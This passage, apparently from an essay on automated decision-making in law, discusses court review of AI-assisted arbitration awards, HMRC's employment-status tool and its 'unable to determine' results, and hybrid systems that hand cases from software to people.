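A party who loses an arbitration can ask a court to set the award aside, usually on grounds such as an unfair procedure. A contributor to a discussion in Mealey's (2026), a legal publication, sees due process and the enforceability of awards as the main legal difficulty for the AAA's system. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, in what seems to be the first decision of its kind. It also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance if the award contained no glaring errors, such as invented cases. Detection would be especially hard for a party who never sees the machine's draft. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) says that AI is leading to more challenges to awards.

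Court review helps most when people can reach it with their rights intact. Someone who used Blue J's forecast came to the Tax Court in the same position as anyone else, but a party who loses under an AI-drafted award is already bound by it and can challenge it only on a few grounds.

### Software that declines to answer

A system can also send a case to a person before anybody objects. The HMRC tool has three possible results: employed for tax purposes, self-employed, and "unable to determine". HMRC's usage figures after a 2019 redesign show that about a fifth of results were "unable to determine". That is roughly forty times the share of Content ID claims that uploaders dispute, though the comparison is loose because the user loses only an answer when the tool declines to decide.

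Declining to answer can prevent many errors. Suppose a well-calibrated model classifies 1,000 workers, giving 800 answers with 95 per cent confidence and 200 with 60 per cent. It should get 40 of the first group wrong and 80 of the second. If it passes the 200 doubtful cases to a person, it avoids two-thirds of its 120 mistakes. But this works only when the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and a model can give the same answer every time to a question that divided a panel of judges. The HMRC tool has a similar but cruder weakness, since it declines only where its designers expected doubt.

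Somebody also has to be available to take over from the software. A worker whom the HMRC tool cannot classify can spend a week finding an accountant. When a lane-keeping system under the UN regulation reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take the wheel, and it can begin stopping the car if nobody responds within 10 seconds.

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, an essay in the symposium *Common Law for the Age of AI* (2019), the law professor Tim Wu studied how Twitter and Facebook controlled hate speech with a combination of software and human reviewers. Wu concluded that machines were a long way from displacing courts. He expected most legal decision-making to end up as a similar hybrid, which he thought could be good "if done well".

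AI has improved greatly since 2019, so Wu's view of how far off displacement is may need revising. His prediction about hybrids has held up better, since the AAA's arbitrator is one and Content ID includes a form of human challenge. Much depends on how cases get from the software to people. The AAA sends every case to a person, which limits the savings, and the HMRC tool sends the ones its authors thought doubtful. YouTube relies on uploaders to object, so a film critic with a strong fair use defence but no spare time will probably never get a hearing, while a persistent uploader with a weak defence may get as far as a counter notification.
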